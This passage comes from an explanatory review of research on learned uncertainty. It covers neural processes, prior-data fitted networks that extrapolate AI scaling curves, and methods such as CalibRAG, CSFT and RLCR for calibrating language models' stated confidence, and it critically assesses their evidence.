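DANP uses a normal distribution to produce its alternative curves, the approach that the two earlier papers had set out to replace. When all the models trained directly on smooth one-input curves, DANP still did better, scoring 0.921 against 0.864 for the bootstrap version and 0.856 for the martingale version. A transformer without any alternative curves scored 0.904, so most of the improvement came from a better network rather than a better source of uncertainty. On faces, the bootstrap version beat DANP by 2.292 to 2.027, though DANP had learned both faces and handwritten characters in a single model.

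In *Test Time Scaling for Neural Processes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the learned bell curve is still often miscalibrated. They use small additional networks to move samples from it, in several steps, towards the posterior that the trained model implies, while leaving the original model unchanged. They report better predictions and calibration, but each prediction takes more computation, which offsets some of the savings from amortization. The refinement also can't correct a posterior that is wrong because the training tasks were unlike the new one.

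### Extending a scaling curve

Neural processes can train on real or artificial tasks. Prior-data fitted networks, which *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) describes as closely related, usually train on data simulated from a chosen prior. Their designers can easily build in complicated beliefs about the data, because they only have to write a program that generates examples, without a formula for how probable each example is.

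*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses such a network to predict how much an AI model will improve with more data or a larger size. Juho Lee was one of eight authors, from several institutions. Developers usually fit a curve to results from small experiments and extend it to the scale they are considering. A typical curve is y = ax^(−b) + c, where y is the error, x is the amount of data or the model's size, and c is a floor. A single curve gives no error bars, even though a very expensive decision may depend on the prediction. If the error has barely changed so far, the model may have reached its floor or be about to improve sharply.

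The prior simulates curves of three shapes. The error can fall smoothly, fall in two to four different stretches, or fall, rise and fall again. The last shape, called double descent, sometimes occurs in real networks. A program picks a shape, draws its parameters at random and adds noise. The network, NSL-PFN, was trained on 1.6 million such curves. It is given the early part of each curve and assigns probabilities to 1,000 ranges of values for each later point, so its error bars need not be symmetrical. Prediction takes a single run per curve.

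Lee and colleagues tested it on real curves, most of which vary the amount of training data rather than the model's size. The table shows a typical error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.03 means roughly 3%. The "broken" power law smoothly joins several power-law segments.

| Test curves | Power law with floor | Power law with slow start | Broken power law | NSL-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
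| 44 for language tasks | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 from a language model collection | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| 16 with double descent | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

NSL-PFN has the lowest error in every row, but not on every task within the rows. On machine translation, its error was 0.025, compared with 0.021 for the power law with a slow start. Lee and colleagues think the translation curves are so simple that allowing for double descent makes the predictions worse. Removing rising stretches from the prior lowered the error on the language tasks from 0.019 to 0.015, but raised it on the double descent curves from 0.033 to 0.051. They had also adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones. If those real curves included the test curves, the comparison favours their method.

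They also compared NSL-PFN's error bars with those from sampling the parameters of each formula. NSL-PFN was the best calibrated on three of the four groups, but its mean squared gap between stated and actual coverage was still between 0.05 and 0.11, or a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points. Errors along a curve tend to be correlated, which can inflate this figure if it is calculated separately for each curve. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

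In the simulation, when the known part of a training curve ends in a falling stretch, the rest of the curve always continues that stretch. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because a sudden change after a steady fall is nearly impossible to foresee, and allowing for it would make the error bars very wide. The network's confidence after a steady fall therefore partly reflects their decision to exclude such changes. In their one acknowledged failure on double descent, the known points fell steadily and the curve then rose.

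### When the new task is unlike the training tasks

The examples of the hares and lynxes, the repeating curves and the unexpected rise all support the main objection to learned uncertainty, that the error bars describe the training tasks and may be wrong on other tasks. A network could fail this way because it approximates Bayesian inference badly, or because it approximates it well but with an unsuitable prior.

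In October 2026, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues at LMU Munich, who are not part of Lee's laboratory, separated these causes in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They studied networks that classify rows of a table. They built a simulated prior for which sampling could closely approximate the correct Bayesian answer, trained a network on it, and compared the network's answers with those from sampling. The two were very close. This is good evidence that amortization does not itself make the uncertainty unreliable, at least on tasks that are common under the prior.

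A small error remained, mostly on a few inputs that are probably rare under the prior. The error appeared as disagreement between networks trained separately on different simulated data. Beyond about 10,000 training data sets, adding more reduced how often two networks chose different classes on real test cases only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing network size helped slowly, and averaging several networks worked better. Averaging eight full-size networks, each trained for 27.5% of the usual number of steps, roughly matched the official version of the same model. This takes 2.2 times as much training in total, but the eight networks can train at the same time.

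In real use, an unsuitable prior adds further error, and Hülskamp and colleagues do not establish how much. They found that networks disagreed more on data sets outside the prior's range, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Agreement is less reassuring, as with the second patient at 0.55. For example, eight copies of a scaling-curve network trained under the rule above could all predict a continued fall, with narrow error bars, just before the curve turns upwards.

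## Can a language model learn to say how likely it is to be right?

A language model usually gives one fluent answer to a question, with no estimate of how likely it is to be right. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite experiments by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues in which users relied more on a model's answers the more confidence it expressed. Users relied heavily on very confident answers whether they were right or wrong.

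A model's stated confidence needs to be informative if people are going to follow it. Lee's group has tried two ways to achieve this. One uses a separate forecaster to predict whether an answer will lead the user to a correct decision. The other trains the model itself to state a better confidence estimate.

### Forecasting whether a document will help

The forecaster is part of CalibRAG, which Jang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. CalibRAG builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and the model reads the results before answering. RAG supplies facts that the model never learned, but it can also make overconfidence worse. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was given a retrieved document, it answered more questions correctly, but its ECE (the gap between confidence and accuracy) also rose.

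One question was which US president was the first to be impeached. The search returned a passage about the proceedings against Richard Nixon, who resigned before the House could impeach him. A model trained to rate its own confidence gave a rating of 9 out of 10, and the simulated user answered "Nixon". CalibRAG chose a passage about Bill Clinton, which mentions in passing that Andrew Johnson was the first president impeached, and gave it a confidence of 92%.

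To train the forecaster, Jang and colleagues needed to know which documents lead to good decisions. They simulated the user with a language model, because collecting thousands of human decisions would be expensive:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turns a factual question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about the first president to be impeached". The search program returns 20 documents.
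2. Llama reads one of the documents and writes a paragraph of guidance.
3. Llama then plays the user, who reads the question and the guidance and answers ten times. GPT-4o-mini marks the answers.
4. The share of correct answers becomes the document's label, b.

The forecaster f(t,q,d) takes the request q, the document d and a number t that describes the user. It is Llama again, with a small set of trainable weights added and a single output between 0 and 1. Training minimises

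−b ln f − (1 − b) ln(1 − f)

If seven of the ten decisions were right, b is 0.7. The loss is then 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.93 for an overconfident forecast of 0.95. Because the forecaster needs only the request and the document, it can rank 20 documents before the model writes any guidance.

In use, CalibRAG passes the highest-scoring document to the model and shows the user the score. If that score is below 0.5, it rewrites the request more precisely and searches again. On a set of biomedical questions, this second search raised accuracy only from 35.0% to 36.0% and worsened ECE from 0.250 to 0.267.

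On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, CalibRAG reached 42.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.106. Two other programs for reordering search results reached 38.5% and 35.0%, with ECEs of 0.248 and 0.477. CalibRAG had an advantage on ECE, because the other programs score how relevant a document is, and their scores were not designed as probabilities of being right. Jang and colleagues also trained the less accurate of the two programs on CalibRAG's data. Its reported ECE fell to 0.008, but its AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one) was 0.62, compared with 0.72 for CalibRAG. The same row of results has a Brier score of 2.555, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so the ECE may be wrong too.

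A fairer comparison is with other methods that train a model to express confidence. The table shows results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| How the system expresses confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "likely" | 39.4% | 0.453 | 0.57 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is true | 37.7% | 0.248 | 0.74 |
| A number from 0 to 10 | 34.4% | 0.192 | 0.67 |
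| CalibRAG | 42.7% | 0.060 | 0.77 |

The competing methods used the first document the search returned, while CalibRAG could choose from 20. This explains some of the difference in accuracy but not much of the difference in calibration. On a similar set of questions, CalibRAG without reordering still had an ECE of 0.078, while the 0-to-10 method had 0.208 even when it reordered the documents by its own scores.

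CalibRAG also had the lowest ECE on three sets of medical questions, although its forecaster had trained only on general knowledge. Its ECE was still 0.241 on one set and 0.225 on another. On the third it was 0.063, with equally large variation between runs. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69 on all three.

### The simulated user

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that no person took part in the experiments. A real user may know enough about Nixon to distrust the guidance, or may follow it for reasons a language model doesn't share. Jang and colleagues repeated the tests with two other models as the user, and CalibRAG kept its lead. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of Llama, but it is still weak evidence about how people would behave. The score may also affect the decision it predicts. The simulated user saw only the guidance when the labels were made, but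 a user of the finished system also sees the score and may reject good guidance because the score is low.

The number t is harder to defend. It is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the simulated user picks its words. Jang and colleagues use it to represent traits such as risk tolerance, with a low temperature for someone who wants a quick and reliable decision and a high one for someone open to exploring alternatives. But two doctors can agree that a diagnosis is 70% likely and still act differently because one is more afraid of missing the disease. Their risk tolerance affects what they do with the probability, not the probability itself. Raising the temperature makes the simulated user's answers more erratic, which changes the chance that they are correct. Including t did improve the forecasts for that user, particularly at high temperatures, where a forecaster without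 it was overconfident, but t is only a setting of the simulation.

### Asking the model for a number

If a model could report its own chance of being right, a separate forecaster would be unnecessary. Researchers call this report verbalized confidence, and without special training it tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

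Michael and colleagues also devised a test in which the correct probabilities are known from US life tables. The model guesses how long a person of a given age and sex will live, and gives the probability that the guess is correct to within a set number of years, such as five. Models that reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. For the narrowest range, one year either side, the average stated confidence was 34%, while the correct probability was about 10%.

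Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Asking Is Not Enough* that how a model is asked also matters. Sanz-Guerrero (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26%. Some of the overconfidence therefore seems to come from the answer being the model's own.

In June 2025, Jang, one of Lee's PhD students, and four co-authors including Lee posted a preprint on training a model to state better numbers. Their method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), begins by having the model attempt each training problem ten times. If six attempts succeed, the label is 60. The model then trains on text that contains the problem, a solution and the label, with a loss that counts only the confidence:

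loss = −log p(label | problem, solution, answer)

The loss does not include the words of the solution, but training can still change them because the same adjustable weights produce both the solution and the number.

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on roughly 750 primary-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the GSM8K test problems, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.81. On MATH-500, a harder set of secondary-school problems that the model had not trained on, AUROC reached only 0.63.

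The preprint mainly emphasizes a side effect of the training. The trained model wrote longer solutions when its confidence was low, and these often included checks of its own work, although no training example demonstrated this. The pattern also appeared on MATH-500 and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Length is weak evidence of checking, however, because hard problems take more steps to solve, so low confidence and long solutions would be somewhat correlated even without any checking. The team also found that some low-confidence solutions got stuck in long, repetitive loops.

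### What a low calibration error can hide

An ablation in the preprint replaced the labels with random ones to test how much the real labels contributed. This raised ECE by only about 0.05, to about 0.11, roughly half its value before training. Random labels contain no information about which answers are wrong, so about two thirds of the improvement in ECE did not depend on that information. The preprint nevertheless takes the result as confirmation that accurate labels are critical.

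A model can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones, like the earlier model that gave every answer 0.72. An overconfident model can therefore eliminate much of its ECE just by learning to state lower numbers. This makes the rise in AUROC much better evidence for CSFT than the fall in ECE, but the rise was modest on unfamiliar problems.

The labels limit what the model can learn. If it solves a problem six times out of ten, the label is 60 for every solution to that problem, right or wrong. The model learns to recognise hard problems, which is useful, but the labels don't train it to spot the mistake in a particular solution. In the preprint, confidence stated before the solution was about as well calibrated as confidence stated after it, as one would expect if the number mostly reflects how hard the problem is.

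The team also tested whether the model's confidence could be used to decide when it should retry a problem. The model stated its confidence before solving each problem, and if the confidence was below 40, the team prompted it again to try a different approach. This applied to 226 problems in the GSM8K test, and retrying raised the number of correct answers among them by about 106. In the two lowest-confidence groups, accuracy rose by 55 points or more, so at least 55% of the first answers there must have been wrong, which shows that low confidence did pick out weak answers.

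It is less clear how much the retry itself contributed. Asking for confidence before the solution lowers the model's accuracy, so it would probably have solved some of the 106 problems with the ordinary prompt. A better baseline would be a single attempt with that prompt, or a second attempt without mentioning low confidence to the model.

### Confidence that does not carry over

Outside GSM8K, CSFT was tested only on reasoning tasks. *Confidence is Not Universal*, which the preprint's five authors and Seungyoo Lee presented at ICML in 2026, tested whether the training carries over to other kinds of tasks. It confirmed the preprint's findings on reasoning tasks. Confidence training on one such task often improved calibration on others without reducing accuracy, and the models again wrote longer solutions and checked their own work.

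It also reports a limit that was not in the preprint. Training on a task that mainly requires finding the relevant passage and copying the answer from it helped with similar tasks, but made both calibration and accuracy worse on reasoning tasks. The paper's explanation is that a stated confidence of 60% is the chance that a chain of steps is sound in a maths problem, but the chance that the model has found the right evidence in a search task.

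The solution was to split confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is, and to train the model on both. This restored transfer between the two families of tasks with supervised fine-tuning alone. The paper's statement that universal calibration "fails" therefore applies to training with a single confidence score. One model can apparently handle both kinds of task if the labels separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

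Other groups have found similar limits with quite different methods. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted confidence from a model's internal activity and found no consistent benefit when the method was transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) studied AI agents, which work through a task in several steps. A calibrator trained on short factual questions worked on HotpotQA, where the agents' behaviour looked similar, but transfer between different kinds of reasoning task was harder.

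### Reasoning models with more weights

Much of the 2026 work uses models with at least 8 billion weights that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours those that earn a reward. These models are not obviously better at judging how likely their answers are to be right. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for its confidence in its answers on MATH-500. Its stated confidence averaged 99.5% and had an AUROC of 0.57, while 80% of its answers were right.

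One remedy is to include confidence in the reward. A method called RLCR gives each solution

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0.95 costs 0.90, while a wrong answer at 0.2 costs 0.04. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and saw the same split as in the CSFT ablation. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, the model's success rate dropped by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

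Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's behaviour before training. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model produces, and they prove that it pushes the model towards or away from a value in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. So a model that outputs "30%" once in a hundred attempts hardly learns when 30% would have been right.

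Their solution, CalibSFT, is similar to CSFT and is applied before the reinforcement learning. It makes 50 attempts at each problem and labels each attempt with the average of the problem's success rate and that attempt's result. For a problem with a 60% success rate, a right solution gets a label of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3, where CSFT would give both 0.6. CalibSFT then picks training examples so that low, medium and high labels are equally common. Starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy. These results are good evidence for the general idea behind CSFT, and for the suspicion that its labels leave something out.

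*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also supports supervised training. Supervised training cut the calibration error of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while two common methods of training on rewards or preferences made confidence less reliable. The paper also used the scores much as CalibRAG does, searching for documents only when confidence was low. This kept 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on a set of trivia questions with 58% of the searches.

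Ni and colleagues doubt that the model should learn confidence with the same weights that it uses to solve problems. Their alternative, CoCal, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. On five sets of maths problems, CoCal had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for RLCR, and RLCR's accuracy was 9.9 percentage points lower. After training on maths alone, CoCal had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, where two rivals had 0.354 and 0.483. This suggests that confidence learned on one kind of task can sometimes carry over to another. However, CoCal needs access to the model's internals and does not improve the confidence figure that the model gives when a user asks for one.

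Asking a model the same question several times can also improve its confidence estimate, without any training. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They averaged the stated confidence with the share of attempts that agreed on the most common answer. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.69 for one stated confidence, 0.78 for two attempts combined, and 0.82 for eight. CSFT's 0.81 came from a single answer by a much smaller model, which suggests that training can save a good deal of repeated computation. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because stronger models make fewer mistakes on GSM8K and those that remain may be harder to spot. The combined method worked less well on law questions, where the AUROC was 0.57 for one stated confidence and 0.68 with eight attempts.
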